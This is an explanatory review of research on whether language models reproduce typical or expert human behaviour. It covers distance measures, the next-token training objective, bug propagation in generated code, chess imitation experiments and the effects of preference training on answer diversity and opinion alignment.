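# Whether language models reproduce average rather than expert human behaviour

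## What "average" and "expert" mean when a model is compared with people

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. People of every skill level produced that writing, so when a model answers a question or makes a choice, it may reproduce the behaviour of a typical person, an expert, or neither. Studies of this question often seem to contradict one another. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) attributes part of the disagreement over simulated opinion surveys to differences in how researchers measure resemblance. The words "average" and "expert" add to the confusion because each has several meanings, and a model can fit one without fitting the others.

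Whether a model should behave like an average person or an expert depends on its use. A market researcher who replaces customers with a model wants ordinary choices, mistakes included, while a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients would consider the same behaviour a defect. Even a skilled model may weigh errors differently from the people affected by its decisions. In the triage experiments of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), capable models all ranked patients well, but each model's default behaviour implied its own weighting of one kind of error against another, and there was no reason to expect doctors or patients to share that weighting.

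Military planners face a similar problem. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts played a wargame, taking the roles of decision-makers in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Language models of the time separately simulated the players. The two sets of responses agreed broadly but differed significantly in individual actions. How much the agreement should reassure a defence ministry depends partly on what people without that expertise would have done in the same crisis.

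### Models, personas and baselines

Language models are normally trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The second, post-training, uses instructions, human preferences or checked answers to turn the base model into an assistant. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), most researchers who use models as stand-ins for people have worked with post-trained ones, which are easier to obtain and prompt. Their findings about "language models" are therefore usually about assistants.

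A model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens and drawing one. Temperature sets how random that draw is; near zero, the model almost always takes the likeliest token. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner or a general. Researchers often use answers to persona prompts in place of answers from human participants in surveys or experiments. The literature calls these answers simulated respondents.

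Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used ratings from 522 people of how accurate various political headlines seemed, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each rating, they wrote a prompt containing the headline, the participant's political affiliation and, where available, details such as age, gender and education. They took a single number from each of GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, with the temperature at zero. At that setting, two participants with the same description who saw the same material get the same simulated rating, although two real people with the same politics and schooling may well disagree.

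The lay baseline is the measured answers of people without special training in the subject, and the expert baseline is those of people with professional training or a proven record in it.

### Senses of "average"

"Average" often means only that a model gives the typical answer, the one most common in a given human population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found an extreme case in text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model. It tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 per cent.

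Reproducing the whole spread of answers is a harder standard than matching the mean. If six people in ten choose one option, a model that meets this standard chooses it about six times in ten and chooses the other options at the rates people do. Models often fall short, and the finding that their answers vary less than those of the people they simulate is called loss of variation. A model can match the mean and still get the distribution wrong. If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 has the correct mean, even though nobody chose 3. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in an experiment on Korean instant-noodle purchases. Models that matched the human means well could still produce distributions further from the human one than a crude baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

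*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out that a model could reproduce the spread of answers in a population perfectly and still assign every answer to the wrong person.

Lost variation matters for decisions as well as for surveys. If five advisers are each right on 70 per cent of cases and err independently, their majority vote is right on about 84 per cent. A majority vote among five copies of one model that all get the same 30 per cent of cases wrong is still right on only 70 per cent. Voting does not remove correlated errors, which are mistakes that several decision-makers make on the same cases.

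"Average" can also mean middling skill, which requires correct answers to score against. This is quite different from giving the typical answer. If 60 per cent of people answer each of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, they average six correct answers, but a model that always gives the most common answer scores ten. If only 40 per cent are right on each question, people average four and the model scores zero.

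Lastly, a model may be average in that it writes what is common in text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when counting the letters in a list, was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This does not resemble an average person's error, since people count 29 letters about as well as 30. Frequency in text also does not track frequency in life. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes, citing earlier work, that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

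### Senses of "expert"

Calling a model's behaviour expert can mean that the model does what professionals do, that it is correct, or that it gives the answer on which experts agree. Researchers tend to use expert agreement when no answer key exists. A comparison with what professionals do must also specify whether it concerns their habits or their recommendations, which are measured separately. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, for instance, studied both the security practices of experts and non-experts and the advice they give.

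A person's professional standing can be a poor guide to their accuracy. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops with 123 participants from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated their own and one another's expertise, then estimated facts from their field. They agreed closely on who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings. After discussion, the correlation between a person's standing and the size of their error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, where a negative figure means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant. But the workshops were small, with 13 to 25 people and at most ten questions each, and five of the six correlations were negative, so a modest advantage for better-regarded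 people could have gone undetected. The study supports distrust of status as a shortcut for judging accuracy, though Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally beat lay people on facts within their own field.

Whether people become expert with experience depends on the field. Judgement improves with experience where feedback is quick and unambiguous, as in weather forecasting. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions. Such expertise seems unlikely to develop for crisis decisions, because few people have seen the outcomes of more than a handful.

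A model that resembles experts can still be wrong, since a whole profession can agree on a poor answer. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with human experts on assessments of people with neurodevelopmental disorders and found that both made inconsistent decisions about disability certification. The two groups differed, however, on a measure of intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.0, while the experts averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 8.1, so the models' scores varied much less.

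Mixed results are not contradictory once these senses are kept apart. The model in the ten-question example always gives the typical lay answer and, on questions most people get right, outscores nearly all of them. Other results fit no human group. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks and found that the models made close to optimal choices, but through processes fundamentally unlike those of the participants.

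*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports a comparable result for procedures that use ranked lists of preferences to make assignments, such as pupils to schools. Under some of these procedures, an honest list is always at least as good for the participant as a false one, yet people in laboratory experiments often submit false ones. Models acting as delegates reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects did in comparable settings. But the models also departed from the theory, since they were not always more truthful under a procedure with this guarantee than under one without it.

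### A worked example

An invented example shows how researchers measure resemblance numerically. A question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Among lay people, 60 per cent choose A, 30 per cent choose B and 10 per cent choose C. Among experts, the shares are 20, 70 and 10 per cent.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

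Here pᵢ is the share of answer i in one group and qᵢ its share in the other. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no answer in common. A model that always answers A has a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4 from the lay baseline and ½ × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.8 from the expert baseline. The table adds some other models.

| Model's behaviour | Shares of A, B, C (%) | Distance from lay baseline | Distance from expert baseline |
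|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Always B | 0, 100, 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Even spread | 33, 33, 33 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Half lay, half expert | 40, 50, 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exact copy of lay people | 60, 30, 10 | 0 | 0.4 |

The model that always answers A gives the typical lay answer but does not reproduce the lay population. Its distance from lay people is 0.4, the same as the experts', and a model that picks at random comes closer. Real surveys show the same effect. Averaged over the survey questions Meister and colleagues used, always giving a group's most common answer scored about 0.71 and spreading answers evenly across the options scored 0.36, where lower is closer. GPT-4 scored 0.23 when it wrote out the percentages it expected and 0.55 when the researchers took the percentages from its next-token probabilities, so the method of getting answers can matter as much as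 the model.

Total variation ignores the order of answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both score 1, even though "a fair amount" is closer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore preferred the 1-Wasserstein distance, which places the answers on a scale and measures how far the shares must move along it to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation also does not depend on which answer is correct. If C is correct, the models that always answer A or B are both wrong, and so are nine in ten experts.

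A model's distance from people should be compared with the distance between people, because they also differ among themselves. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a distance of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels and human labels on its fine-grained categories, which looks less poor beside the 0.45 between the human labellers. Small expert samples make the comparison less reliable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compares six models, including GPT-4o, with six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. With six people, a single changed answer moves a share by 17 percentage points and can move the distance by 0.17.

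A study with only an expert baseline can't show whether a model is closer to experts than to lay people. The half-and-half model in the table is 0.2 from the expert baseline, but it is equally close to the lay baseline. Both groups have to answer the same questions, because otherwise any difference between the baselines might come from the questions. The two groups also have to answer those questions differently. A model's distances from the two baselines can't differ by more than the distance between the baselines, which is 0.4 in this example. Where lay people and experts answer alike, no model can resemble one group more than the other.

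## What predicting human text leads a model to imitate

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a base model to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next in the text. The model gets no instruction to resemble any person or group, so any resemblance to people at this stage comes from that procedure alone.

### The training objective

The penalty for a single token is −log q(y | x). Here x is the context, meaning the text so far, y is the token that follows it, and q(y | x) is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The same context can continue in different ways in different texts. If p(y | x) is the share of texts that continue with y, the average penalty for that context is the cross-entropy:

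L(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how much the continuations vary, and no model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual shares. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two match. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the text.

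Suppose 60 per cent of texts continue with A, 30 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average log loss of 0.90, using natural logarithms. The loss is 1.10 for a model that spreads its probability evenly, and 1.85 for one that puts 98 per cent on A and 1 per cent on each of the others. The training objective therefore penalises always predicting the typical answer. Reduced variation in a model's output must have other causes, such as imperfect learning, a low temperature or post-training.

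The optimal prediction depends on how often each continuation follows the particular context, so it differs from the average of all authors. If half of all authors write "colour" and half write "color", the best prediction without further clues gives each spelling 50 per cent. After a paragraph containing "favourite" and "neighbour", it gives "colour" close to 100 per cent. A model that stayed at 50 per cent would match the average of all authors but receive a higher penalty. Real models only approximate the optimum, since most long passages occur once in the training data and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

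### Inferring the author from the context

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the target of training as a weighted mixture of authors:

f(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) fᵢ(y | x)

The term fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that author i would continue the context x with y, and g(i | x) is the probability that the author is i, given x. Predicting text well therefore depends partly on working out who is writing.

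In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 texts, experts wrote 200 and other people wrote 800. A careful opening occurs in 60 per cent of the experts' texts (120) and 10 per cent of the others (80). Experts therefore wrote 120 of the 200 texts that open carefully, so a careful opening raises the chance that the author is an expert from 20 to 60 per cent.

The predicted continuation changes accordingly. If experts go on to give the right answer 90 per cent of the time and other authors 30 per cent, the best prediction gives the right answer a probability of 42 per cent with no clue about the author, 66 per cent after a careful opening and 36 per cent after a careless one. Even if the model were certain that an expert was writing, the probability would rise only to 90 per cent, because the model would reproduce the experts' mistakes too.

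Chess is convenient for testing whether real models make this kind of inference, because players have ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined a model trained only to predict the next character in records of games. He trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe did significantly better on this model than on one with random weights, which suggests that the model estimates skill to predict moves. The 500-point gap between the groups makes the test fairly coarse. Karvonen chose this gap because most players in the data had similar ratings, so even a probe on the model with random weights missed a player's rating by only 215 points on average.

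Evidence from ordinary prose is less direct. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful authors share traits, such as a formal style, and that a model infers from the context whether the text comes from such authors. Probes that predict whether a model's answer will be truthful offer some support. The paper leaves open whether the shared traits track truth or only the surface features of truthful writing. If they track only surface features, a model would continue a confident error in professional prose the same way it continues sound advice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still describes as a hypothesis the broader idea that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the people in its data.

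### Continuing code that contains bugs

If a model infers an author's skill from the context, poor work in the prompt should lead to more poor work. OpenAI researchers tested this on Codex, a model for writing code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They used 158 programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them, with errors such as counting one step too far. Before each problem, the prompt contained three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

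The researchers thought that confusion from unfamiliar input was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains many mistakes like those in the buggy examples. The effect also grows with model size, which fits the idea that the model infers from context how careful the programmer is. A larger model predicts text better, so it should detect more signs of carelessness.

Later experiments mostly support the same conclusion, although they measure different things. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four CodeGen and InCoder models half-finished programs to complete. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9 per cent to 0.5–3.1 per cent when the code they were given contained a potential bug. This test is harsher than the one on Codex, because a model could succeed only by working around the flaw. *LLMs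 are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that models completing bug-prone code were about as likely to write a buggy version as a correct one. Of the bugs they wrote, 44 per cent were identical to the historical bug that programmers had later fixed.

Copying from training data does not fully explain models' errors. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), models produced known bugs more often than the corresponding fixes, although their training data contained fewer of the bugs than the fixes. A model that only matched overall frequencies would have produced the fixes more often. The paper cautions that its collection of bugs may over-represent errors that models are prone to generate.

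*SoK* (2025), however, found no statistically significant effect from showing models flawed code. It gave six models either a function with a security flaw or the repaired version, using 200 functions in all. The flawed version raised the rate of vulnerable code by only 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. The paper concludes that modern models resist reproducing flaws from a single example, but a sample of 200 could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

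The most thorough recent test suggests that the effect depends on how much the new code has to draw on the old. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five coding agents, which are models that explore and edit a project's files. The researchers removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked the agent to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. All five agents did worse in the insecure version, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure solutions fell from 91 to 42 per cent.

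In a separate experiment, three of the agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to consult. The gap between secure and insecure surroundings was only 7.8 points, much closer to the *SoK* result. Warnings about existing bugs reduced the agents' tendency to copy flaws but did not eliminate it.

Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause, since the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. The experiment by Sun and colleagues confirms that the Codex behaviour persists in current systems, but it does not show that pretraining still produces it, because these agents have all had extensive post-training and programmers also expect new code to follow a project's conventions.

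### How imitation can exceed the people imitated

A model that makes each choice as often as people do performs as well as those people do on average. Lowering the temperature changes this by favouring the most likely choice. For example, 40 per cent of players might find the right move in a chess position, while the other 60 per cent split evenly among six wrong ones. The right move is then the most likely, because each wrong move has a share of only 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, the model plays the right move 40 per cent of the time. This rises to about 73 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and practically 100 per cent near zero.

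The outcome reverses if people tend to make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of the ten yes-or-no questions. If half of the players make the same wrong move and 40 per cent make the right one, a model near zero temperature plays the wrong move every time.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves and tests when a model can score higher than the best of the people who produced its data, which the paper calls transcendence. This cannot happen at a temperature of 1 if each person is equally likely to have produced each example, because the model's score is then the average of those people's scores, which cannot exceed the highest. It can happen at a low enough temperature if always choosing the most likely answer scores higher than the best person.

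The researchers trained models called ChessFormers, with 50 million parameters (small by current standards), on games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and results but no board, rules or ratings. Each model learned only from players rated up to a cut-off of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500, but at a temperature of 1 neither played above the level of its training data.

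Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Compared with a temperature of 1, the lowest temperature raised the expected chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

The third model did not surpass its 1500 limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who does. As support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cut-off. But three data sets are thin evidence for this explanation, and a limit on what such a small model can achieve without seeing the board would produce much the same result. They also say that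 removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Majority voting is only one way for an imitator to surpass its sources. Abreu and colleagues call it skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In their experiments, they trained models on paragraphs about invented people and places, written by simulated authors with partly false beliefs. In the denoising experiment, each author knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors. With 100 such authors, a model at zero temperature answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

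The effect they call skill selection can occur even when most people share a misconception, as long as people who understand the subject write more of the text about it. If 90 per cent of the public misunderstands a point of law, but lawyers who understand it write 70 per cent of the text on it, the most likely continuation is correct. In the simulations, a model trained on text by authors who each knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts could be almost perfectly accurate. This required many authors who wrote mostly about their own subjects, and accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

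Skill generalisation, which means combining facts that no single author knew together, proved much harder. A Llama 3.2 model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. All of these results come from artificial data, so they show what can happen under stated conditions but not how often those conditions hold in real text.

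### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in his widely discussed post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it. He rejects the common inference that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the smartest human author. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a later essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, also rejects this inference.

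One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. The writer of the line "8633, 89, 97" only has to multiply 89 by 97, but a reader who has seen only 8633 must factorise it to predict the rest, which nobody can do if the primes are large enough. The results section of a scientific paper is also harder to predict than to write, because the next words depend on how an experiment turned out, which no author had to foresee. In much other text, the model must immediately predict words that took their authors hours of revision.

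Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Someone who can predict which errors you will make must know a lot about you and the subject. An actress with that knowledge could play you convincingly, including your errors, without being as error-prone as you. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models came to solve it by thinking as humans do.

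Cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, so the training objective does not itself limit a model to human ability. We can infer much less from this about what a particular model has learned. A model that can't factorise large numbers will spread its probability over many possible answers and incur a higher loss. For a model with limited capacity, the simplest way to predict a systematic human error may be to follow the same faulty steps, which is imitation in a fairly literal sense. In practice, a model can at most learn how often random slips occur.

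A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objected that its title is about what the models are, while its arguments concern only the task. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that almost any task, including chess or calculating the digits of pi, leaves room for performance above the human level. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives another reason not to infer a system's nature from its objective. According to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the human brain also organises itself by predicting its next input.

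*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model imitating a weak player retains the ability to imitate a strong one. The study used Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move a player with that rating would make. The researchers selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then used probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal activity. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating.

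The researchers next retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layer only on the model's activity at the highest rating. Maia-2 set to a low rating therefore looks rather like Yudkowsky's actress, since its internal activity still contains most of what is needed to choose the better move.

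This result is limited because the retraining used the correct moves as its target, with a separate layer for each concept, and a layer trained on one concept usually made play worse in positions that depended on another. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, and they did not claim that language models work the same way. If language models do, a base model's beginner-like answer is poor evidence that it lacks an expert's knowledge. Greater ability would not eliminate such answers either, because the objective rewards reproducing a beginner's errors more accurately.

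### Text as a record of people

Even a model that predicted text perfectly would not represent the public accurately, because some people write far more than others. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people with a view on some question, ten write 50 posts each, 100 write one post each and the rest write nothing. The ten frequent writers, who are 1 per cent of the people, supply 500 of the 600 posts, so a model that matches this text exactly has learned mostly from them.

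Whether this brings the model closer to experts depends on who the frequent writers are. Doctors may write most of the text on a rare disease, while untrained enthusiasts may write most of the text on a popular diet. Abreu and colleagues identify a condition for skill selection, which is that people write more about what they know. They built this condition into their simulations and did not measure how far real authors meet it.

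Text is also an incomplete record of what people do. Chess is unusual because the record of a game contains every move by both players, including blunders, so the chess experiments are a favourable case for learning behaviour from data. Most decisions leave no such record. A base model learns about how leaders act in a crisis from news reports, memoirs, histories and novels, whose authors chose which decisions to describe.

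## How later training changes whom a model resembles

Developers usually begin post-training by fine-tuning a base model on example answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. They then adjust the model's probabilities according to a score for each answer, and the source of the score affects whom the model comes to resemble. Some scores come from human raters, who say which answers they prefer, and others come from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Many assistants are trained with example answers and both kinds of score.

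### Training on human preferences

Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers estimate a reward r(x, y), a number for how much raters like answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference in reward matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters choose A half the time if the rewards are equal, and 73 per cent of the time if A's reward is higher by 1.

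The developers then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used it to train models on raters' choices without estimating a separate reward first, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as:

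π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the old probability, π* is the new one, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward / β).

Suppose a base model answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the ratio of A to B by exp(2), or about 7.39, which raises it from 1.5 to about 11 and makes the split roughly 92 to 8. Raters choose B about 27 per cent of the time, but the trained model gives it only about 8 per cent of the time. If the model had started at 50/50 with a β of 1, it would have ended at 73 to 27, the same split as the raters, and a smaller β would have exaggerated the majority's preference.

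Preference training can also make a less common answer the most common one. If B has the higher reward in the same example, its share rises from 40 to 83 per cent. The formula has no separate term for correctness, so training moves the model towards experts if the raters can tell expert advice from plausible advice, and otherwise towards whatever sounds good to them.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

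Raters may also favour text simply because it is typical, meaning familiar and predictable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases this hypothesis on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe statements that are easy to process.

They tested it on HelpSteer, a data set in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then measured how probable each answer was according to two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted this equation:

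r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the weight raters give to typicality, and ε is noise. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM, so raters tended to find the more typical of two equally correct answers more helpful. Part of this could be a preference for quality rather than typicality, because such answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more probable.

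Putting this reward into the training formula gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

Among equally useful answers, training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ and then rescales the probabilities. This works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, γ is 2.14 and a 60/40 split becomes about 70/30. If β is 0.1 instead, γ is 6.7 and the split becomes about 94/6. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

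The sharpening helps only when the most common answer is right, as with low temperature in the chess experiments. When a request has thousands of acceptable answers, as a request for a joke does, the model keeps giving the same few.

It is less clear how much of the lost variety comes from preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B, differed from one another at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With an ordinary request, the score was 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8 per cent after preference training. Most of the fall therefore came before preference training, although the base model's score may be high partly because it follows the request less closely.

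*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with a different result, in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It found that fine-tuned models can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target from either direction. It acknowledges that preference training has been shown to reduce diversity, and that collecting more preferences does not remove the raters' bias.

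Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. On this account, a request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets something close to the range the base model learned. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states in this way, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text, whereas ordinary requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

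In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On a scale from 1 to 4, human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a plain request for several jokes and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found little advantage over simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once.

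The method can also make a simulated person more realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play people in conversations where someone tried to persuade them to donate to a charity. The models' donations were closer to those of human participants than with ordinary prompting, although their language was still more complex. Recovering the base model's variety does not guarantee realism, because text is an uneven record of people.

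### Opinions after tuning

A study by Santurkar and colleagues gives early evidence that post-training can change whose views a model reflects. They put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models were closest to people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models were relatively closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift.

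The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with the tuned text-davinci-003. A score of 1 means the model's answers have the same distribution as the group's.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
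| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model is further from every group in the table, including liberals. It looks liberal because it moved away from liberals less than from conservatives. It resembles every group less mainly because its answers collapse onto a single dominant view, as they did on Joe Biden. When the researchers compared the tuned model with only the most common view in each group, it matched liberals and moderates well.

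Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier system, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They do not claim that these raters caused the shift, because OpenAI's production systems used other, undisclosed data. Agreeing with educated people on abortion or gun control also does not make a model an expert, because a degree is not professional training in those questions and the polls had no correct answers to score.

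### Questions on which people agree or differ

A model whose own answers have become narrow may still be able to describe how other people would answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this with 45 models and 20 data sets covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices and factual questions. Each model had to predict the distribution of answers in a human group. The score builds on the total variation distance from the earlier worked example:

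S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread across the options scores 0. The lay population in that example split 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and a model that always gives its most common answer would score −50. (The published scores divide by the average distance over a whole data set, which avoids extreme values on single questions.)

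Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, so its predictions were still, on average, closer to an even spread than to the human answers. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Tuning helped larger models, raising Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6, but could harm small ones such as OLMo 2 7B, which fell from 2.6 to −21.4.

The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on near-consensus questions. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that, the tuned models scored worse than the base models. The correlation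 between disagreement and gain was −0.94, but it was calculated from group averages, and individual questions must scatter more widely.

The researchers estimated that tuning directly raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making their predictions less spread out. They attribute this narrowing to the training objective. Pretraining minimises KL(p ‖ q), which heavily penalises a model for ruling out answers that people give. Preference training minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises answers outside the favoured region but lets the model omit some good ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ideal solution in the formula above is already concentrated whenever β is small.

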